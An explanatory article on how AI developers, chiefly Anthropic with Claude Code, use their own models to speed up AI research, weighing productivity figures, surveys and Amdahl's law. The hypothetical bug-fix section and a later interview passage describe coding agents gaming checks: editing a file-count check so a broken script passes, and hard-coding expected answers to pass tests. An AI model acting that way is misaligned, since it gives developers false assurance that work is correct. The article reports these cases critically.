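# How AI developers use their own models to speed up their research

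## The internal feedback loop and the claims made for it

Engineers and researchers at companies that develop large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, use those models in their daily work, often before the public can. Software companies call this use of their own products dogfooding. An AI model, unlike accounting software, can also help build its own successor. In this internal feedback loop, staff use the current model in their work on the next one, which then helps them with the one after that.

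People disagree about how much the internal feedback loop matters. The most extreme version of the idea is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors. In its full form, this would happen without human work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government and universities. It reports that some observers see the early stages of self-improvement in what the companies already do, while others see something closer to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

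### What laboratory staff do all day

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produce new AI models. Toner and colleagues split it between two jobs, which overlap in practice. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor runs to keep them from crashing, fix bugs, look for ways to save resources and assemble datasets.

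*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, gives a finer breakdown of over sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It rates how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. At AL0, AI adds nothing. At AL1 it is an occasional convenience, and at AL2 it speeds up parts of a task that a person still leads. At AL3 it does large parts of the task while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At AL4 it completes most of the task from a high-level request under a person's supervision, and at AL5 it works with little or no human involvement. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgement, which it calls quite subjective.

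These tasks depend on one another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the work as a long effort to get one improvement into a core model, in which people design the improvement, write an evaluation for it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch the bugs, and integrate it into the main training run. A failure at any step can hold up all the others.

Coding agents have changed this work more than any other tool. A coding agent is a model that reads, writes and runs code over many steps towards a goal a person has set. An engineer types a request such as "find out why this test fails", and software around the model lets it open and change files, run the program and read the error messages. The result of each step becomes input for the next, and the engineer can interrupt at any point. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company's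 staff copied short snippets of code from chatbots into text editors from 2023 to 2025. Agents then began to edit whole files, and by 2026 they could run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents.

### Three routes from use to a better model

A hypothetical bug shows how such use could improve a model. Dana, an engineer, maintains the script that feeds text to a model during training. The script divides 1,000 text files equally among 64 machines. Each machine gets 15 files, for a total of 960, and the script drops the other 40 without warning. Those 40 contain most of the mathematics, but nobody notices they are missing until the new model does badly on a mathematics test.

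A coding agent can speed up research without anyone changing the agent itself. Dana gives the problem to an agent, which counts the files at each stage and finds the gap in forty minutes. She would have needed a day to find it alone. The corrected training run starts a day sooner, and the next model arrives a little earlier or is a little better.

The agent's first answer, however, was bad. Dana's script checked the files read against the files on disk, and the agent edited that check to accept 960 files. Dana noticed and told the colleagues who build the agent. They could change the software around the model so that the agent must ask before editing a check, which might take days. They could also pass the case to the people who train the next model, who collect similar cases and train the model not to do this. That retraining might take months.

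Dana's session leaves behind a broken script, a wrong fix, a right fix and a check that reliably tells the two fixes apart. A colleague turns these into a test by removing the right fix and giving the broken script to every new model, to see whether the model gets all 1,000 files read without tampering with the check. The same package can serve as a task for reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training in which a model tries tasks and the developer's software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

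The distinction matters because heavy use alone shows, at most, that work gets faster, and any paying customer of a coding agent can get the same speed. A customer can also complain about the edited check, but retraining the model requires access to it, so a company that only rents a model depends on another company's priorities. Published figures on how much a developer's staff use its agents therefore don't show whether that use feeds back into the models through repair or records.

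There is at least testimony that AI speeds up research. One successful machine-learning researcher at the Georgetown workshop said that on well-chosen tasks AI did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. His claim depends heavily on the choice of tasks, and Toner and colleagues also cite a study in which AI tools slowed some developers down. Still, they say private conversations convinced them that the heavy use inside companies is real and not marketing.

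Anthropic has used records of its own research sessions to compare its models' choices with those of its staff. Its researchers reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which staff had worked with Claude, the company's model, on open-ended problems such as a training run that kept crashing. They picked 129 moments where the person had taken a detour, showed various Claude models only the work before the detour, and asked each for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. The best model of April 2026 won 64% of these comparisons. The sample favours the models, since Anthropic chose moments where it knew the person had gone astray; on 127 moments where the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20%. The test is more useful for comparing models over time. An outsider could not easily build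 it, because it consists of real research sessions whose outcomes the company knows.

The routes can overlap when speeding up one person's work directly produces more training material. An employee of an AI company told the workshop that he used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new RL environments, the simulated workplaces in which a model practises tasks, far more than he could have made by himself.

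### The argument in premises

From these routes some people draw a conclusion about which skills AI models will acquire first. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Staff at AI laboratories use new models earlier than other people do, and on demanding work.
2. They can act on what they learn, by repairing the tool or retraining the model.
3. Their work is largely code, and a computer can check much of it automatically.
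4. So models should improve early at AI R&D.

The boldest claim is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about the coming years at an invented company, OpenBrain. In late 2025 OpenBrain finishes a model that is good at many things but "great at helping with AI research". A note gives three reasons: the company prioritised those skills, it could train on its own large codebases, and code makes automatic feedback easy. In another note, OpenBrain finds that its model is weak in obscure programming languages and generates training data in them to repair the weakness. It then trains the model to use the office chat program so that it fits into the company's workflow.

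Toner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming a race or a plan. They say laboratory staff have a "dual advantage". Staff know their models well enough to give them suitable tasks, and because AI R&D is the work developers know best, they drift towards building and testing models in ways that help with it.

The laboratories mostly assert parts of the argument rather than argue for them. OpenAI says that it aims to build an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Anthropic says that AI is already accelerating the development of AI. In these documents, neither company bases its statement on its staff's use of its own models. Both documents do confirm the motive that the scenario gives OpenBrain. That motive complicates the argument, because a company that works hard to make models good at AI research will probably succeed whether or not its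 staff ever report a bug. A laboratory that never used its own product would still train it on code, because customers pay for coding tools. Strong coding models are therefore weak evidence for the loop. An improvement that someone can trace to a particular complaint or set of records would be better evidence.

The argument's premises also have weaknesses. Staff who know a model well avoid what it does badly, which makes them productive but perhaps poor at finding its faults. A newcomer who asks for the wrong thing in the wrong way runs into problems that an experienced colleague has not seen for a year. Research engineers spend much of their day on code, but there is no automatic check for whether an experiment was worth running. Anthropic concedes that large gaps remain in choosing goals, in engineering as well as research. The argument is stronger for the engineering half of AI R&D than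 for the scientific half.

There is a separate dispute about how well these skills would transfer to work outside AI research. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop found it self-evident that a model able to do AI R&D would succeed at many other things. Others questioned this because an AI company can easily record how AI research is done, but has much more difficulty getting records of how hospitals or factories work. On this view, a company might automate its own research and still have a model that needs slow, costly adaptation everywhere else.

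### Older versions of the idea

In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, called this kind of strategy bootstrapping. His group built computer tools for writing and sharing documents, then used them for its own work, including building the next version. Engelbart's reasoning, an early description of the speed route, was that people who improve tools should get the improved tools first, because any gains help them make further improvements faster.

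Research on product development offers a closer precedent for repair. In *Lead Users* (1986), the management scholar Eric von Hippel argued that market research is weak for very new products because most potential users have too little experience to say what they need. He proposed asking lead users instead, meaning people who have a need months or years before it becomes general in a market and who expect to benefit a great deal from a solution.

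The best-known test took place at 3M. In *Democratizing Innovation*, von Hippel (2005) describes how he and four colleagues compared two ways of finding product ideas in the same five divisions at the same time. Lead-user teams of three or four people looked for users with extreme needs, partly by asking each expert to name someone more expert. Other teams used 3M's ordinary methods, such as focus groups with major customers. The researchers compared the ideas that 3M had funded, 5 from lead-user teams and 42 from the others. Forecast annual sales in the fifth year averaged $146 million for the lead-user ideas and $18 million for the rest. All five lead-user ideas were the basis for major new product lines, compared with one of the other 42.

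The eightfold difference is between sales forecasts, not actual sales. The researchers checked how far 3M's past forecasts had missed and cut all the figures by 25% to compensate. This made the dollar amounts more cautious but left the ratio unchanged, since both groups took the same cut. If 3M's managers were more optimistic about new product lines than about extensions of old ones, the real gap would be smaller. Five ideas is also a small sample, 3M did not assign projects at random, and von Hippel was testing his own theory. Expected profit margins were similar, at 22% for the lead-user ideas and 24% for the others.

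The result is also hard to apply to AI laboratories because 3M's teams looked outside the company, often in other fields, while a laboratory that listens to its own staff does nearly the opposite. Von Hippel's example of such a field is aircraft braking, which had antilock brakes before cars did. An earlier study of software for designing circuit boards is a better match, because the lead users there had built features for their own in-house work. Over 80% of 173 ordinary users preferred a design with those features to three alternatives. That study also measured only what people said they would choose, but it suggests that what specialists want can be widely shared.

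Whether this holds for Dana depends on which of her needs is considered. Many programmers will want an agent that leaves their checks alone, so in that respect she is a lead user in von Hippel's sense. But she is merely unusual in needing an agent that understands how 64 machines share out training data. Very few programmers will ever need that, so fixes made for her could make the model better at her job and no better at most others.

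### What the published figures can show

AI companies publish many numbers about their internal use of AI, and these measure different things. Adoption figures, which cover how many staff use the tools, how often, and at what cost, are the weakest evidence that AI speeds up research. They show only that staff find the tools worth using. The next weakest is the share of code that AI wrote, usually measured as a share of merged code, which is code accepted into a company's shared codebase. AI can write a large share of the code without saving any time if engineers spend as long checking it as they would have spent writing it.

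Output measures count what staff produce, such as lines of code or experiments per person. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. OpenAI also acknowledges that code counts are easy to gather but that their relation to research progress is uncertain. Its researchers run more experiments than before, but they also have far more computing power.

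Uplift is how much more people accomplish with AI than they would without it, so measuring it requires a comparison with a situation nobody observes. Researchers can ask staff to imagine that situation, or they can run an experiment in which some people work without AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes fourteen measures for companies and outsiders to track, points out that the results of such experiments depend on the participants' skill and the choice of tasks, and that trends are hard to read when the experiments are repeated years apart with different people. Benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, avoid those problems, but they mostly cover software engineering, with cleaner goals and shorter tasks than real research. A rising score is therefore a sign that automation is getting closer, but it doesn't measure how far off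 automation is.

The strongest measure, and the hardest to obtain, is the pace of AI progress itself. Chan and colleagues propose one version, which tracks how much the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls each year. If a score takes half as much computing this year as last, efficiency has doubled. *AI 2027* defines a related quantity, the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. The definition includes the time that experiments take to run as well as the time spent writing code. However, it covers only progress from better algorithms. The scenario attributes about half of all AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, so if computing power keeps growing at the same rate, a multiplier of 1.5 makes overall progress about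 1.25 times faster.

### Why faster coding is not faster research

Much of the gap between output and pace comes down to a rule from computer science called Amdahl's law. Take a job that lasts one unit of time, and let *p* be the share of it that becomes *s* times faster. The untouched part still takes 1 − *p*, and the accelerated part now takes *p*/*s*. The whole job therefore becomes faster by a factor of

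1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If coding is 30% of the work and becomes 8 times faster, the work takes 0.7 + 0.0375 = 0.7375 of its original time, so it is about 1.36 times faster overall. Making the coding infinitely fast would raise that only to 1.43, because the other 70% would take as long as before. If coding were 80% of the work, the same eightfold gain would make the whole 3.3 times faster. Coding's share of the work, *p*, matters more than the coding speedup, *s*, but companies publish much more about *s*. The share *p* is the fraction of working time that went into coding before the tools arrived, not the percentage of code that AI now writes.

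The formula also assumes that the rest of the work takes as long as before, which may not be true. If checking the extra code adds 0.1 to the other work, the total becomes 0.8375 and the gain falls to 1.19. At Anthropic, human review became a new bottleneck as engineers pushed more code through the organisation. Computing power can be another, since an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week takes just as long whoever wrote the code.

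But *p* can grow. If agents learn to review code and then to plan experiments, tasks that had been bottlenecks become part of the accelerated work. Anthropic already uses an automated reviewer to read every proposed change. Experts at the Georgetown workshop disagreed about how far this would go. Some expected AI to take over one bottleneck after another until research sped up by factors of ten or a hundred. Others expected it to automate only the tasks that are easy to specify and check. A third possibility was that research would keep generating new kinds of work that only people can do.

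Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle this dispute in advance, because each side can fit the other's best examples into its own view. People who expect fast progress can blame a model's trouble using a mouse and keyboard on the software around it, while sceptics can say that any task AI takes over was one of the easy ones.

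## Claude Code at Anthropic, from internal tool to product

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, started as one engineer's experiment and spread among the company's engineers before the public could try it. Its developers have described in several interviews what annoyed them and their colleagues and what they changed in response, so an outsider can try to follow the internal feedback loop. Anthropic has also studied how the tool changed its staff's work. Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic employees talking about their own product.

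### From experiment to daily tool

When Boris Cherny joined Anthropic as an engineer in September 2024, the company already had a coding agent, a research project named Clide. Cherny did not know about it and wrote his first code change by hand. His colleague Adam Wolf rejected the change for that reason, Cherny recalls in Every's *Transcript* of a podcast interview. Cherny then gave Clide the task. It took about a minute to start and about five minutes to do the work, and he had to correct the result, but he had not known that a model could do this.

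Claude Code grew out of Cherny's attempts to learn Anthropic's programming interface, which lets other software send requests to Claude. He built a small chat program that ran in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, so that he wouldn't have to design anything more elaborate. It took him a couple of days, he says in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. When he asked the program what music he was listening to, the model wrote a short script to query his music player, in a language he did not know. He posted this on Slack, the company's internal chat service, and got two reactions.

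The program became useful once Cherny let the model run commands and write code. In *Claude Code*, a May 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast, he describes giving it first to the core team and then to all of Anthropic's engineers and researchers. The chart of daily users went almost straight up for days. Casey Newton, who interviewed Cherny for Platformer, reports that 20% of engineers used it on the first day and half were using it within five days. In Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026), Cherny remembers the chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking whether he was forcing engineers to use it.

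He said he was not, though Wolf's reaction to the handwritten code suggests that newcomers could expect some pressure. Staff also used the tool for free, and a few ran up more than $1,000 in a day, while the average active user was spending about $6. Heavy use inside Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that the tool was worth what it cost to run.

Cat Wu, an early user, used the tool to make charts from large amounts of data. She sent Cherny so much feedback that he asked for her when his team needed a product manager.

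Anthropic released Claude Code to the public in February 2025 as a research preview, an early version for people to try while development continued. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that it was just a bullet point in the launch of a new model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cherny told Platformer that any product Anthropic built had to involve coding, partly "because that helps us build better coding models". He was directly stating the motive behind the internal feedback loop, but he said this in 2026, when the product was already a success, and hindsight may have simplified his account.

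### What staff complaints changed

Anthropic's staff get new features before customers do. They call this "ant fooding", after their nickname for themselves, ants. Wu told Every that 70 or 80% of technical employees used Claude Code every day and that someone posted in its feedback channel about every five minutes. By July 2026 the team required a feature to reach a minimum number of active internal users, and to keep a minimum share of them, before public release. Auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user, ran inside the company from January 2026 and reached customers on 24 March.

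The most complete account of a complaint leading to a change in Claude Code concerns a small feature. Cherny was annoyed by having to switch between two terminals, one for Claude Code and one for his own commands. He asked Claude for ideas and decided to let users run a command directly inside Claude Code by typing an exclamation mark before it. The model also sees the output. He had Claude build the feature, then shipped it. Because he could fix the problem himself, nobody had to write a report or argue for priority. The feature changed only the software around the model.

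A bigger change was in how the agent finds relevant code in a large codebase. Early versions built an index of the code and retrieved passages related to the request. The team tried several variants of this, then let the model run as many ordinary text searches as it needed. Cherny told Latent Space that this beat everything else by a lot. When the hosts asked on what benchmark, he said mostly "vibes", with some internal benchmarks as well. Wu later made the more modest claim that text search is as accurate as the index and easier to run, because an index goes out of date whenever somebody edits the code and has to be stored securely. She and Cherny agree about what changed and about the practical reasons, but not about whether the searches got better. Staff who try two versions can say which they prefer, but it is hard to learn much more from their impressions.

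Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, built the feature that lets Claude ask the user questions during a task. He told Willison that whether a question was welcome depended on the user's preferences, which made automatic testing difficult, so the team relied mainly on colleagues' reactions.

Anthropic's engineers have also used Claude Code to fix its own problems faster. An engineer whom Cherny names only as Jeremy connected a very early version to a Slack feedback channel. A bot read the complaints and passed them to Claude Code, which wrote proposed fixes. Cherny no longer remembers what share of the fixes were good, but recalls that it was high enough to persuade him to work this way. Later the team had Claude identify duplicate bug reports and draft a fix for each new bug.

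The evidence that staff complaints improve the model is much weaker. Wu said in 2025 that most of Anthropic's research team used Claude Code daily, and that encountering the model's failures made them easier to target in training. Her example was Sonnet 3.7, which took instructions too literally. Cherny added that if someone asked it to make a test pass, it might write the expected answer straight into the code, which is close to what Dana's agent did with her check. But Wu was describing a problem the company was still trying to solve. Neither of them identified a particular complaint, the training tasks it led to, or a later model that behaved better as a result.

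In their later interviews, neither Cherny nor Wu traced a staff member's complaint to a change in a trained model. Asked by Every how the model and the tool influence each other, Cherny said that researchers use the tool and can improve what they see failing. When Willison asked in 2026 how closely the team worked with the people who train the models, Wu said that they met often to discuss what the next generation should be able to do. Some complaints can be traced to changes in the tool, but the only evidence that they also shape the model is testimony from people who are in a position to know.

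Wu said that when a faulty code change causes an incident, the team adds that change to a set of tests for its automated code reviewer, so that future versions of the reviewer have to catch it. The team also ranks user complaints, according to Wu, and writes tests for the model's worst habits, such as telling people that it is time to go to sleep, or finishing two parts of a five-part job and asking whether to continue. It runs its tests on each new model before switching to it. A complaint can therefore affect which model people get, and how soon, even if nobody trains on it.

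### What staff missed

In March and April 2026, customers complained that Claude Code had got worse, and Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problem through internal use or its tests. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes the company had made.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning that the model does before it acts, because long reasoning could make the program look frozen. Internal testing suggested that answers would be slightly worse but arrive much faster. Customers disliked the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

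The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the agent kept losing track of why it was doing things. Human reviewers, automated reviewers, several kinds of test and employees' own use of the product all failed to catch the bug. An experiment that ran only inside the company and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning made the bug harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week.

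The third was an instruction, released on 16 April, telling the model to keep its messages short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but broader tests then showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after its release.

Many employees used a version of Claude Code that Anthropic keeps for trying out new features, so they tested those features better than they tested what customers were using. Anthropic has since promised that more of them will use the exact public build. The company believes that the deletion bug also used up customers' usage limits faster than normal, which employees may have been less likely to notice because they get the tool free. Anthropic credited users who sent in reports or posted examples its engineers could reproduce with finding the faults.

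### The August 2025 study

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed about 200,000 internal Claude Code sessions from that month and the previous February. It published the results that December as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's best models at the time of the survey were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so the study describes a much weaker tool than the one Anthropic's staff have now.

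| Measure | Earlier | August 2025 | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of daily work that involves Claude | 28% (a year before) | 59% | Staff estimates |
| Productivity gain from Claude | 20% (a year before) | 50% | Staff estimates |
| Longest run of actions without human input, average per session | 9.8 (February) | 21.2 | Session records |
| Human messages per session | 6.2 (February) | 4.1 | Session records |
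| Task complexity, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 3.2 (February) | 3.8 | Session records |
| Share of sessions that built new features | 14.3% (February) | 36.9% | Session records |
| Share of sessions on code design or planning | 1.0% (February) | 9.9% | Session records |

The productivity gain, a form of uplift, is the average of respondents' own estimates of how much Claude added to their productivity. About 14% said Claude had more than doubled it. Most of the gain was extra output. For almost every type of task, respondents on balance reported spending a little less time and producing a good deal more. For example, someone might spend slightly fewer hours a week on debugging and fix many more bugs.

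Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. This included dashboards, documentation, extra tests and exploratory work that had never been worth an engineer's time. Wu had described the same thing to Latent Space a few months earlier. Customer support would report a bug, and ten minutes later an engineer would have a fix and admit that without Claude Code the bug would have gone into a long backlog. In the session records, 8.6% of tasks fixed small annoyances of this kind.

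As a rough calculation, suppose an engineer would complete 100 units of work without Claude and completes 150 with it. Claude is involved in 59% of the 150, or about 88 units, and 27% of those, about 24 units, are tasks that nobody would have done otherwise. Nearly half of the 50 extra units are therefore work that had not seemed worth doing before. If that work is worth little, the useful gain is closer to 25% than to 50%. This calculation treats averages over many people as if they described one person, and assumes that respondents were thinking of shares of output, not hours.

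Anthropic's pre-training team, which helps to train Claude, used 54.6% of its Claude Code sessions to build new features, and much of that work consisted of running additional experiments. This is the study's most direct link between Claude Code and the development of the next Claude model. The additional experiments may be very valuable, but Anthropic does not report their results.

Despite all this use, more than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Some took the phrase to mean work that needed no checking, and others took it to mean work that needed only a light check. On either reading, a person steered Claude or looked over the results in most of the work that involved Claude.

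The session records do show the agent working for longer by itself. Between February and August, its average longest run of actions, such as editing a file or running a command, more than doubled. Staff also gave it harder tasks. A typical task at the earlier level of complexity was to find out why a program couldn't load one of its parts, and at the later level it was to build and tune a system for caching data. New features and planning made up a larger share of sessions and small repairs a smaller one, but these shares don't show how much more feature work staff did in total. Anthropic says the change could reflect better models or teams finding new uses for the tool.

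### What staff delegated and what they kept

Engineers mostly gave Claude work whose results they could check quickly. They also gave it self-contained pieces of larger projects, throwaway research code, and simple jobs in areas they did not know well, such as one engineer's problems with Linux. Some of the work was boring, and on average, respondents said they would not have enjoyed 44% of the work they did with Claude.

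Engineers kept high-level design for themselves, along with decisions that depended on taste or on knowing how the company works. In the survey, productivity gains were smallest in design and planning. Engineers also did short tasks themselves. One did not use Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes, and another said that explaining how his team's code worked would take longer than making the change. Several expected the division of work to keep changing as the models improved.

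Outside users divide the work in much the same way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In the average session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

This division probably limits what a company can learn from its staff's sessions. If engineers mainly delegate work that is easy to check, their session records will contain many tasks that suit reinforcement learning, but far fewer examples of someone deciding which experiment deserves a month of computing time, because staff made those decisions outside the sessions.

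Some respondents spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude because they had to debug and clean up its code and understand code they hadn't written. Others spent longer for better reasons: they tested more thoroughly, explored unfamiliar codebases, or persisted with problems they would previously have abandoned. The survey cannot show how much of the extra time went to cleanup and how much to additional work. It is also unclear how other people used the hours they saved.

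The interviews also raised a problem for the repair route. A developer that relies on its staff to notice the model's mistakes needs them to keep that skill, and several people worried that they were losing it because they wrote less code themselves. A security engineer described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of idea a talented junior colleague might have, and said that it took experience to see what was wrong with it. One engineer sometimes avoids Claude, even on problems it could solve, to maintain their skills.

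### How well the figures hold up

For the comparison with the previous year, respondents in August 2025 had to recall how much they had used Claude in August 2024 and how much it had helped. Claude Code did not exist in August 2024 because Cherny had not yet joined the company. The session records start only in February 2025, so nothing in the study can confirm the 28% or the 20%. People who had come to depend on the new tool may well have underrated what they used before.

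The sample probably overrepresents people with strong views. Anthropic got 68 responses by posting the survey in internal Slack channels and the other 64 by messaging 207 people in 20 teams, a response rate of 31%. The interviewees were the first 53 people to reply. The survey was also not anonymous, and it was about the employer's main product. Anthropic acknowledges all of this and advises readers to treat the self-reports with caution. It also cites a finding by METR, a research nonprofit, that experienced developers overestimated how much AI had helped them. Anthropic responds that its staff avoid giving Claude the kinds of task that slowed METR's developers down, which is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the same interviews.

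The results are hard to apply elsewhere because Anthropic's engineers had early access to the newest models, free use of them, and colleagues who could fix the tool. The company says the findings probably don't generalise to other organisations. However, expertise may matter less than one would expect. In sessions from outside users, people the classifier rated as novices at their task reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for those rated intermediate to expert. If the same holds for staff, their skill gives them a large advantage over beginners but only a small one over other competent professionals.

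Cherny's account of his own work suggests that a 50% productivity gain is possible. He told Platformer that typing code used to take up perhaps half of his day. This is one engineer's recollection, but it gives a value for *p* in Amdahl's law, the share of the work that gets faster. With *p* at one half, typing would have to become three times faster to produce a 50% gain overall, which is conceivable. Even instant typing could only double productivity. The 14% who claimed more than that must have gained on other parts of the job as well, such as debugging, or have counted tasks they would never have taken on before, or have been too optimistic.

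When Anthropic's engineering organisation adopted Claude Code, the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that were accepted) per engineer per day rose by 67%. Anthropic says this "roughly corroborates" the self-reported 50% gain.

The two figures have different baselines. The 50% compares working with Claude to working without it. The 67% compares engineers who had Claude Code with engineers who did not yet have it but could already use Claude in other ways. By the staff's own estimates, a person who would have produced 100 units without Claude produced 120 in August 2024 and 150 a year later, a rise of 25%. It is fairer to compare the 67% with this 25% than with the 50%, but the periods may not match because Anthropic gives no dates for its count of pull requests.

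Pull requests therefore seem to have grown much faster than the productivity that staff reported. Engineers may have underestimated their gains, or they may have split their work into smaller changes. Small repairs that nobody used to bother with would also raise the count, since a one-line fix counts as much as a month's work on a new system. The company had no comparison group of engineers who went without the tool, so newer models or other changes in the same period could explain part of the rise. The 67% is good evidence that more code changes went through, but it doesn't show whether the staff's estimate of 50% was right.

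## Anthropic's 2026 figures on how much of its work Claude does

Anthropic's 2025 study relied largely on what staff remembered and estimated, but in 2026 the company published figures drawn from its codebase, session records and internal documents. Most of them appeared in June in *When AI builds itself*, and an index of how much AI R&D Claude does followed in September. The models had improved a great deal since the 2025 survey. By April 2026 Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, which METR estimated had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours.

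### Who writes the merged code

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's public release in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher estimate of 90% or more, which The Decoder used in its headline about the June report. The 80% figure covers only lines merged into production code, while the leaders' estimate also includes scripts and experimental code that someone may run once and throw away. Agents are well suited to writing throwaway code, so including it should raise Claude's share.

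The 80% probably understates Claude's share even of production code, because Anthropic's attribution system misses some of the lines Claude wrote. The lines it doesn't credit to Claude also include some that nobody typed, such as code that other programs generate.

Suppose engineers merge 1,000 lines of code and the system credits Claude with 800. Of the other 200, a code generator produced 50, Claude wrote 50 without getting credit, and people wrote 100. Claude then wrote 850 of the 950 lines that a person or a model wrote, or 89%. Both 50-line figures are hypothetical, because Anthropic doesn't give the size of either gap, but they show that 80% and 90% could both be fair descriptions of the same code.

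A line counts as Claude's regardless of how much a person contributed to it, even if an engineer spent a morning working out what the change had to do, explained it to Claude in detail and rejected two bad versions. The share is good evidence that Anthropic's engineers now type little of their code. One employee wrote in an internal discussion that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. But the share doesn't measure how much work it took to get the right code from Claude.

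### Eight times as much code

The number of lines of code merged per engineer per day is a better measure of output. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models started to work for longer on their own. Anthropic's chart shows it at about 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024.

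Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and as 2021 to 2025 in another. Output was flat from 2021 to 2024, so any of those years would work equally well as the baseline. Including 2025, when output was already rising, would make the multiple somewhat smaller.

The figures for share and volume can be combined to estimate how much code Anthropic doesn't attribute to Claude. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and now merges 800, and Claude writes 80% of them, the other 160 lines are 1.6 times what the engineer merged per day in 2024. This is an upper limit, since Claude's share is above 80%. The remainder would equal the 2024 volume at a share of 87.5%, and at 90% it would fall to 80 lines.

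So the two figures don't show whether Anthropic's engineers write less code by hand than they used to. They probably do, given what employees say and how much of the remainder may be generated code. The figures do imply that Claude wrote at least nine in ten of the 700 extra lines. This estimate combines a company-wide share for one month with a typical engineer's output over a quarter, but small mismatches wouldn't change it much.

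Anthropic itself stresses that eight times as many lines does not mean eight times as much work. One reason is that a model may use more lines for the same job. In an early 2025 METR experiment with open-source developers, ten of them completed some tasks with AI and some without, and they added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's 8 by those numbers gives a rise of between 3 and 6.5 times, but this range is only a rough guide because the experiment was small and its models were much older. Wordier code also does not explain the jump from 2.5 to 8 within half a year well, unless Claude became far wordier in those months.

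The new code may also be worth less than the old. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface, and these errors became a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so the estimate likely overstates the labor it saved. The value of the fixes depends on how much Anthropic and its customers benefit from having fewer errors. That benefit could be large, but it can't be measured by counting lines of code.

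Code output is also rising outside Anthropic. GitHub, which stores much of the world's software, received about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025. By the middle of 2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. These are totals for all users, while Anthropic's figures are per person, so the two aren't directly comparable. But GitHub's totals do suggest that a company can use agents to produce far more code without training any models of its own. Anthropic's eightfold rise is therefore evidence for the speed route of the internal feedback loop, but hardly any evidence for repair or records.

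### Sessions in which nobody had to step in

Anthropic also measures how often Claude Code finishes what its staff ask for. A separate Claude reads the record of each session and counts it as a success if Claude Code clearly did the job without needing corrections. Anthropic reports the results for four levels of difficulty: trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended. Open-ended tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer doesn't know in advance what the answer will look like. Claude's success rate on these reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, which implies a rate of about 26% in November 2025.

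One such task began when a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the machines. Claude went through the running jobs, tried one setting at a time, and found that an obscure debugging option was causing the crashes. It then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two or three days.

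The rise matters most for long projects. If a project consists of five open-ended tasks in a row, and success on each is independent of the others, an agent with a 26% success rate would complete all five unaided about once in 840 attempts, and an agent with a 76% success rate about once in four. Real tasks aren't independent, but the example shows why a moderate improvement on single tasks could soon let agents work alone for much longer. It also shows why an engineer still has to supervise them.

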